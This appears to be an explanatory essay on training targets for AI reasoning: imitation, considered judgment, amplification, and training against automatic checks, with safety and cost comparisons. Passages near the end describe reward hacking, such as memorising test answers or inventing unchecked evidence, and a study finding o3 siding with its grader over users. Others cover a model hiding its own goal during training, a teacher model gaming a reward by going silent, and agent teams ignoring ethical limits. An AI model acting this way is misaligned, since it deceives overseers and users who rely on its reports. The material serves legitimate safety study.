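Carlsmith expects people to differ in this way. He compares asking whose philosophy an AI should do to asking whose values it should have, and leaves both questions open. Dai concludes that philosophers disagree so much, even within a single tradition, that many of their views and methods must be wrong. This follows if the questions have right answers, but if some do not, two people can disagree without either being mistaken, and more reflection may never lead them to agree.

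With either target, a developer has to decide whose judgments to use. Dai thinks developers can impose their own philosophical tradition on everyone else, have AI reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or look for a compromise, and he finds none of these options acceptable.

The choice of training target partly determines which of these a developer gets. Suppose that after long reflection, 60 per cent of people would oppose the experiments on pigs and 40 per cent would accept them. A model that copied their considered answers would express both views in those proportions at temperature 1, but close to temperature 0 it would always express the majority view. Amplification with a single H would reproduce the view of the person the developer had hired as H.

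Hiring many people to play H would not fully solve this if they all shared one model. X would learn a mixture of their conclusions, and in the next round, someone from the minority who asked for help with a moral subquestion would often receive the majority's reasoning. That might show them a good argument they had missed, or it might wear down a reasonable disagreement. The developer could keep the traditions apart by training a separate model for each, but would then have to decide what counts as a separate tradition and which model to consult when the models disagree.

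## Training on answers that can be checked without human judgment

Besides training on a fixed record of human answers or toward people's considered judgment, a developer can reward a better method of reasoning by testing the answers it gives. If the test needs no human opinion, nobody has to recognise the method as better, agree to use it, or decide whose judgment counts. The best-known early example is a program that learned the board game Go from little more than the rules.

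### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs studied records of human games before they played against themselves. In March 2016, one of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) skipped the human games and started with random moves.

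In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that they had trained to predict strong players' moves. This network chose the same move as the person in 60.4 per cent of test positions, and it predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained network within a day of starting to learn, and after three days it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

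AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and gives a probability *p* to every move, along with a value *v* that estimates who will win. Before each move in training, a search program uses the network to look ahead in 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At every step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U, where

U = c × p × √N_total / (1 + N).

*Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *N* is the number of times they have tried the move, N_total is the number of times they have tried any move from the same position, and *c* is a constant. At first the search mostly tries the moves the network favours. As it tries a move more often, *U* shrinks, and the choice depends more on *Q*.

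Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, but the search finds that the first one soon loses a large group of stones. It might spend 200 simulations on that move, 1,300 on the second and 100 on the third. The network then trains toward the shares 12.5, 81.25 and 6.25 per cent. Leaving out a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, its loss is

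(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where π stands for the search's shares and *z* for the result of the game.

The second term is cross-entropy, the loss used for copying people. Here it trains the network to copy its own search, and the improved network then guides the next search. This is the same cycle as iterated amplification, with a search program in place of the person. The first term is the external check, which trains the network on which positions actually lead to wins. Without it, the search could keep steering toward positions that the network had overrated.

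Silver and colleagues then trained a larger version for 40 days and compared it with earlier programs. On their rating scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75 per cent of the time.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, with search | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, with search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, with search | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 |

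Without search, the network immediately plays the move it rates most probable. It was still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 and used 176 graphics processors to search. Distillation had therefore compressed a great deal of lookahead into a single step. But search still added 2,130 points, so the network alone remained far weaker than the system it was trained to copy.

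AlphaGo Master learned by the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some human-designed features. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games. Starting from human games may have limited AlphaGo Master, but the match doesn't prove this because the programs also differed in other ways.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard sequences of corner moves that professionals use, and later favored previously unknown variations. No person had to consider and approve them. So considered human judgment is not the only training target that can take a model beyond human methods, though it could still be the only one for questions that have no external check.

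Go is also unusually easy to check, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and score every finished game. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in its longer training run. Silver and colleagues said their approach applies most directly to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Rewarding a language model for right answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a similar approach to training a language model's reasoning. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned by predicting text, and skipped the usual stage of copying worked examples, so no person wrote or graded the reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised), the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was rewarded only for accuracy and format. A program checked accuracy by comparing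 final answers or running code. The format reward was for things such as keeping the reasoning separate from the answer.

The training algorithm, called GRPO, draws a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right and each right answer earns one point, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more probable and the steps in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so this training works only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

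*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. The model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6 per cent before this training to 71.0 per cent in the paper's first version and 77.9 per cent in a later one. A majority vote over many attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To build the more polished DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and later added rewards based on human preferences. DeepSeek-R1's training therefore included all three kinds of target.

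Rewarding a model for right answers can correct an error that many people share, such as the popular wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, which taking a vote or sampling at a low temperature can't do.

### Whether the training adds reasoning or draws it out

R1-Zero might have learned new ways to reason, or it might only have learned to make better use of reasoning it had picked up from human text. In the second case, copying would still limit what it could do, though the limit would be much higher than its score on a single attempt.

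Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves each problem in 5 per cent of its attempts would have a pass@1 of 5 per cent but a pass@256 of practically 100 per cent. A model that solves 60 per cent of the problems in four attempts out of five, and never solves the rest, would have a higher pass@1 of 48 per cent but a pass@256 of only 60 per cent.

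Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. On mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the models trained on checkable answers did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of one set of mathematics problems before this training than after it. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent as training went on, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

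A model with enough attempts might guess the right number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. The original model had solved 25 very hard problems from a primary-school set, and for 24 of them at least one of its right answers came with sound reasoning. They also found that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could plausibly have written them. They concluded that the training had made good reasoning more frequent without adding any that was fundamentally new.

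Copying did better on this measure. After a small model learned to copy the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, it solved more problems than it had before at every number of attempts. This fits the earlier point that a copying model's limit depends on its source.

The experiments used fairly small open models, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. Several later papers argue that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a project called ProRL found that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that the original model could not solve in many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument for training that introduces problems in a planned order.

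The order in which a model trains on problems could matter. Suppose a problem takes ten steps of the same kind, and a model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, so rewarding complete solutions would teach it almost nothing. It would solve a two-step version about once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If this practice raised its accuracy to 90 per cent per step and the skill carried over, it would solve the ten-step problem about 35 per cent of the time.

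It is more useful to ask whether the original model could find the ten-step solution in a practical number of attempts than whether it could produce it at all. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so the original model could, strictly speaking, already produce the solution. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard training of this kind cannot produce an answer whose probability was exactly zero at the start. But AlphaGo Zero's random network could also have played a brilliant game by luck, and it would be strange to say that it already knew how to play Go.

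Studies of what changes inside the model also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features (patterns of activity linked to certain kinds of reasoning) that were not noticeably active early in training but became active by the end, and treats them as evidence of new abilities. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from a model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 training stages tested, so the model did not seem to get better at representing mistakes.

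Bangera and Gupta's model improved with training from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent on first attempts, and from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent with 256 attempts. They take this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge. It did solve most of the problems before training, which left little room for a larger increase with 256 attempts. But that increase goes against Yue and colleagues' finding that training reduces the range of problems a model can solve.

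How a model starts its answer may account for much of the gain from training. The survey *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that beginning a Qwen3 model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the benefit without any training. It suggests that results often conflict because some models are better prepared for the test problems than others. A model already trained on many similar solutions may only need to be steered toward them, while a less prepared model has more to learn.

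These experiments show that training on checkable answers often strengthens abilities that a model had already learned by copying. They do not rule out that such training can also teach new abilities, as it clearly did for AlphaGo Zero, which was not trained on human games.

### Proofs that no person had found

Mathematics in 2026 provides stronger evidence that AI systems can go beyond what people have written. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of these zeros (leaving aside some easy ones) lie where the hypothesis places them. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum to 67.2 per cent.

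In September, an internal OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, famous math questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes the problem as only the second of the seven to be solved. Quanta Magazine explains that the problem is hard partly because it allows only smooth forces on the fluid, so a proof that relied on awkward, artificial forces would not have counted.

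On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no version for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

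The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar-looking statement. Several proof checkers then accepted every step, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

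People still had to judge one thing: whether the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement. Checking a few lines is far easier than judging 17 million, but if the experts had been wrong, the computer would have certified a proof of something else. External checks therefore reduce the need for human judgment but don't remove it.

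People also contributed to the Riemann proof itself. Torres reports that a Quanta journalist contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Human experts may have supplied some of the direction for the Riemann proof, but they had much less opportunity to do so for most of OpenAI's results.

This shows that models aren't limited to what people had already proved. It doesn't settle the dispute about where their reasoning came from, because they had learned from human text as well as from other kinds of training. A model might find a new proof using mostly familiar techniques, or it might invent some. The Lean community expects mathematicians to spend time explaining the new ideas in the Riemann proof. Until they do, it will be hard to say how much Claude's reasoning differs from that of mathematicians.

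### Passing the check without doing the task

Training against an automatic check rewards any answer that passes, even if it doesn't solve the problem. If a carelessly written check for the bat puzzle accepts any answer containing "59", a model can pass by listing every number from 1 to 60. A program can also pass its unit tests by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers. Developers have to find and close such loopholes, but a capable model may find more of them than they do.

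Checking only the final answer can also reward bad reasoning. A model trained on checkable answers got six very hard contest problems right, but when Yue and colleagues read its solutions, they found at least one right answer with sound reasoning for only four of the six. The survey also describes an optimisation case in which improvements came from superficial rules of thumb. A proof checker is much harder to fool because it examines every step. Even so, the Lean community checked an exported copy of the Riemann proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the check.

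A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and producing that. Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this habit in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The habit is hard to detect because good work usually satisfies both the grader and the user. For example, if researchers teach a programming model that its grader rewards a certain style and the model starts using that style, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too.

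Højmark and colleagues separated these explanations by training the model on invented documents to believe that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another. They then checked which preference it followed, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones.

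This evidence comes from one model family, and the researchers created the conflict on purpose. But it affects what we can expect on questions that nobody can check. A model that has learned to look for true answers might keep looking for them, while one that has learned to satisfy graders might give whatever answer it expects a grader to like.

### Using checkable questions to choose a method

Some evidence suggests that this training also helps with other tasks, though the survey describes that evidence as mixed. In controlled experiments on mathematics, reinforcement learning preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on examples did. But the reasoning that models learned from checkable problems helped much less with general questions than with checkable ones.

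The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed that developers try many ways of reasoning on questions with known answers, then apply those that did best to questions whose answers nobody can check. This would make deliberate use of whatever carries over from the first kind of question to the second. Bentham's Bulldog considered this plan arguably more promising than having each generation of AI philosophers grade the next.

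For example, a developer might compare a method that gives the first plausible argument with one that looks for objections before answering. If the second did better in mathematics, forecasting and medicine, we would have some reason to prefer it in ethics as well. People would only have to accept that methods which work on many other subjects probably work on ethics too, without having to recognise good moral reasoning when they saw it.

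The main objection is that the right methods may differ between subjects. In physics, simple general laws have often been right when they conflicted with strong intuitions. A contest on physics questions might therefore favour a method that gives simple principles more weight than judgments about particular cases. Applying this method to medical experiments on pigs might lead to the conclusion that only the capacity to suffer matters, and so that the experiments are wrong. Success in physics would then have decided a moral question on which thoughtful people disagree, even though we have no evidence that simple principles are more reliable than judgments about particular cases when the subject is ethics.

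The objection applies less to very general habits, such as looking for contrary evidence or giving the same answer when someone rewords a question. Developers could also test how well methods transfer by choosing the ones that do best in mathematics and forecasting, then checking whether the same ones do best on medical or legal questions with known answers. If the ranking held across very different subjects, relying on it elsewhere would be more reasonable, though whether it holds in ethics would still be untested.

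Both the objection and the proposal assume that a developer can specify a method and have a model follow it. But if training selects whole models by their scores, the selected models may have succeeded partly through subject knowledge or tricks that don't help with other questions.

### Judging research before the results are in

Research plans are harder to check than mathematical answers but easier to check than ethical judgments. An experiment eventually produces results, but someone has to choose the experiment before seeing them. We can therefore compare models on tasks scored by experimental results and on tasks scored only by expert opinion.

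*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended tasks from AI research. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. The score depended on how much computing time the experiments needed to reach a given level of performance. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task, though the likely range was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

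In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used expert opinion because they wanted to test judgments that results cannot quickly settle. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored the proposals in each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues estimated that, before discussion, researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent, counting only preferences the researchers felt strongly confident about. Some of the earlier disagreements had simple causes, such as one person misreading a proposal. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on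 these pairs was 77 per cent.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. In the full paper, Baig and colleagues report that this score was narrowly above chance and that luck could explain the other models' scores. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of what AI agents can do.

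With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test cannot reliably rank the models. Fable 5 also scored higher, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, there was some evidence that the models' judgments depended too much on how closely each proposal answered it.

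The way Baig and colleagues chose the pairs also favours people. They kept pairs where researchers felt confident and saw a large difference, and other researchers are most likely to agree on those. A model with equally good but different judgment would not benefit from this selection. A commenter on *TASTE* added that neither people nor the model had the resources to form a considered opinion, because people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model used little text to reason and could not search the web.

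Other tests suggest that models are better at designing studies than at choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) asked models to write research proposals using only papers available in 2025, then compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. The score is based on later publications rather than a panel of judges, but it measures how well a model predicts other researchers' work, so a better idea that nobody pursued would count against the model.

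The difference between the TasteVal and TASTE results may mean that skill at checkable work does not carry over well to judging research. It may also mean that the experts in TASTE were often wrong, which would make agreement with them a poor measure of judgment. Carrying out both proposals in some of the pairs could help decide between these explanations. This would require far more resources than asking for opinions, and it would work only for proposals whose success is measurable.

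## Safety and cost of each target

A developer might accept a less capable model because its behaviour is easier to predict. This is the main reason to choose copying despite its limit, and each more ambitious target makes the model's behaviour somewhat less predictable.

### The safety case for copying

On Arbital, Christiano describes a system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. To make sense of a person being in a machine's situation, he imagines the user operating the machine by remote control. Such a system is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not plot to seize power unless its user would, and we can see why without knowing how the model works inside. An imperfect copy, like the block-stacking robot, loses this guarantee.

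Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the weaker claim that advanced copiers would very probably not cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A copier that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, and training works to remove such differences. Anyone who expects a copier to cause extinction therefore has to explain in detail how training would fail.

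But nobody has ever had the ability to take total control, so the human record gives little evidence of what people would do if they had it. The argument that copying is safe is strongest for a copier whose abilities stay close to human ones, and in that case the limit on what copying can achieve is part of what makes it safe.

### Three objections and their replies

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that copying could be catastrophic. One comes from AI researcher David Krueger, who suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would". A model might learn the simpler rule instead, and the surest way to achieve many goals is to take control of everything first.

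Cohen and Hutter reply that no person has ever planned like this. Even very thorough human work, such as making ever smaller computer chips, looks nothing like it, so a model that planned this way would predict the training data badly. This reply applies to a model that has finished learning, but a network might learn to plan in general before it learns how lazily and cautiously people plan, and we can't be sure how it would behave if training stopped in between.

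Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model that can simulate people working toward goals must contain the ability to plan. The planning part might then conclude that it should take control. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan does nothing by itself. If a model simulates someone planning to manufacture computers, part of it may work out which emails to send and which payments to make, but nothing carries out those steps. The simulated planning would also be ordinary human planning.

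That seems right for a model trained only to copy. But the model can still plan, and a developer who later adds rewards may train it to use that ability for something other than copying.

Cohen and Hutter are more cautious about deception. Hubinger and four co-authors argued in 2019 that a model might acquire a goal of its own, behave well in training so that training leaves the goal alone, and pursue it once in use. Cohen and Hutter apply this argument to copying and give two replies:

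- A part of the network with its own goal would have no reason to believe in a world that continues after the current calculation, because all it ever affects is one prediction.
- Its only useful job during training would be to approve the human-like answer that another part had produced. A constant "yes" would do that job just as well, so training would gradually replace it with something more useful.

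They concede that the second reply is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how developers design the network. The argument gets more complicated if the network uses the same parameters to produce the human-like answer and to pursue the hidden goal. The first reply also has a gap, because today's training text contains many descriptions of how developers train and release AI models, and a model could learn from them that its outputs have later effects.

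### A copier that asks for help

A copier is least reliable in situations unlike any in its record. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a copier that requests an action from its human source when its uncertainty is high.

The system keeps many models of the person and drops those that fit the person's past actions poorly. Suppose two remain. One predicts a 70 per cent chance that the person would approve a refund and a 30 per cent chance that they would refuse it, while the other predicts a 50 per cent chance of each. The system takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it approves the refund 50 per cent of the time and refuses it 30 per cent of the time. It asks the person in the remaining 20 per cent of cases. It never takes an action on its own that either model rules out.

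*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the imitated person in charge throughout, its probability stays within a limit when the system takes over. The system asks the person for help less often as it learns. In a simulated travel agency, it had to recommend restaurants as an employee would, and clients left if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, for about 4 per cent of recommendations, and no client left.

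In that example, the system started with a list of about half a million possible employees that included the real one. Nobody has a list like that for real people. The general version of the method requires considering every possible computer program, which no computer can do.

### Adding rewards to a copier

When developers use rewards to further train a model that copies human answers, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this penalty protects us less than we might hope.

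In an unfamiliar situation, a good copier's predictions of its source are uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions the source would never take. Reward training can then make one of those actions common with little penalty for departing from the copier, because the copier already gave that action some probability. It has been proved that, for an idealised copier, more training data reduces this problem only extremely slowly, since simple new situations keep turning up.

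They tested part of this argument with the open model Mixtral, which played both teacher and student in a conversation. They trained the teacher with a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the total Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model over each conversation, rather than penalizing it. A limit of 10 is enough to turn a pattern with a probability of 1 in 22,000 into one the model always follows.

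An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, the student said nothing back, and the half points added up quickly. The teacher went silent less consistently with a limit of 10. An automated judge preferred the original teacher to the limit-20 version in 89 per cent of comparisons and to the limit-10 version in 85 per cent.

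Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 teaching conversations in the training data looks like this. The trained model had therefore stayed fairly close to the copier but moved much further from the people the copier imitated.

Their remedy is to measure the distance from the cautious copier that asks for help. If that copier's models of the person include an accurate one, actions the person would never take remain forbidden. This would reduce ability somewhat, and they expect "decently-superhuman performance" instead of the best possible. They have not tested it, because nobody yet has a practical way to build the cautious copier.

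### What a team of copies may do

Amplification keeps part of the safety case if the model copies the answers people give with its help. Its theoretical limit is a tree made up entirely of people, whom the developer can choose and instruct. Hubinger hopes that any powerful planning would then come from those people. He accepts that together they might still carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

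Suppose a company asks such a tree how to earn more from its subscribers. One copy lists the customers who rarely open their emails. Another estimates how far prices could rise before most people cancel, and a third writes a short renewal notice. Each job is ordinary, but together they form a plan to overcharge the people least likely to notice. Any copy might have refused if it had seen the whole plan.

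Teams of AI agents already show this problem. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks set in a consultancy or a software company. The teams achieved business goals better but followed their rules of behaviour less well. Agents that worked on narrow parts of a problem overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole problem, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

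These agents were not faithful copies of people, so the result is better evidence about dividing work than about copying. A developer should still test the whole team, even after testing the model its agents are built from.

### Copying an assisted answer or rewarding it

Rewarding answers that an assisted person approves of weakens the safety case further. Hubinger warns that the model may learn to produce bad ideas that sound convincing, or to hide facts from the person judging it. If bad ideas take years to fail, the method will look better than it is. Experiments with OpenAI's o3 have shown that reinforcement learning can make a model favor its grader over its users.

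Rewarding closeness to the person's own answer is safer, but the model can still invent whatever the grader doesn't check. If the person's report on two transit designs runs to 20 pages and the grader compares only the recommendation and the main figures, the model can earn full marks by getting those right and inventing the evidence. If the model were trained by copying, the loss would also cover every word of the evidence.

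A model trained to copy the assisted answer helps produce the answers that it later has to predict. If it planned ahead, it could make its future task easier by giving simple, less useful help. To prevent this, Hubinger wants training to favour models that answer each question without regard to later effects.

He also suggests that the person inspect the model for deception, with the model's help. The person could do this at intervals or make the inspection part of the training score. Including it in the score takes more of the person's time but may stop deception before it starts. The risk is that the model learns to pass the inspection while remaining unsafe.

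### Costs and competitiveness

Safety is only one of the costs to weigh. The table compares the others.

| Target | Human time | Computation | Ability given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers | Little, if the text already exists | Ordinary training | Methods nobody has recorded |
| Slow judgments | Minutes or hours per answer | Ordinary training | Whatever people cannot work out in that time |
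| Assisted answers, copied | Answering questions throughout training | About double in the 2018 toy experiments | Problems people cannot split |
| Assisted answers, rewarded | Grading throughout training | Many attempts per question, plus help for graders | Good answers that graders do not recognise |
| External checks | Writing and repairing tests | Many attempts per question | Skill that only untestable questions would teach |

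Hubinger asks two questions about whether a training method is competitive. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. He points out that building nothing is also safe, in that it causes no disaster, but it does not help anyone deal with the risks from other AI.

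In 2020, he thought that copying assisted answers could be affordable for work that depends mainly on thinking and language, such as general decision-making, but probably not for controlling fine movements. The method would fail on any problem that needs a flash of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce.

Training a model on approval might take fewer resources and produce better ideas than training it to copy human answers, since judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. But a powerful language model could also measure in some detail how close an answer is to a person's, which would reduce this advantage.

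Hubinger also considers training a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, where external checks are often available. If developers could keep the model from reasoning about humans, it would be less able to trick people. It might still be enormously valuable, for instance in curing diseases. But it could not help make other AI systems safe, because that work requires reasoning about humans.

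### A person keeps learning

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that copying a person cannot teach a model to keep improving as the person would. People improve over months and years of work, but a model usually stops changing when its training ends.

Byrnes imagines training the kind of network used in language models on the record of a game-playing program as it improves over a million rounds. We then freeze the network's parameters and ask it to continue the record. The game program improved by changing its parameters at every round, but the frozen network has to reproduce the effects of those changes without changing its own. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. In the same way, a model might imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but it could not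 imitate him spending years building a field that does not appear in its training text.

Commenters replied that a model can write notes and read them later, so it does not have to do all its learning in one step. Byrnes answered that notes help only a reader who can understand them. He predicted that a model trained on text containing no linear algebra could not extend the subject even if given several textbooks on it. Nobody has run this experiment. One commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself.

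Other researchers disagree about how hard the wider problem of continual learning is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

If a copier keeps learning from rewards after its release, we can no longer call it safe on the grounds that it does what a person would do. Iterated amplification avoids part of this problem because it changes the model's parameters in every round while the new target is still what a person concludes. But the learning stops when the rounds stop, and it goes only as far as that person can follow.

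### Choosing a target

The table matches kinds of question with targets. Large projects will usually need several of them.

| Kind of question | Suitable target | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work that most people do well | Recorded answers | Lowering the temperature makes answers worse |
| Questions people get right only after time and research | Slow judgments | Extra time raises confidence but not accuracy |
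| Large questions that split into parts people can judge | Assisted answers, copied | The parts look sound but the whole is wrong or harmful |
| Questions where people recognise good answers but cannot write them | Assisted answers, rewarded | Ratings rise but later results do not |
| Moral questions and others with disputed methods | Assisted answers, copied, from people of several traditions | Conclusions change with the wording of the help |
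| Questions with a reliable test | External checks | The model passes the test but fails a new version of it |
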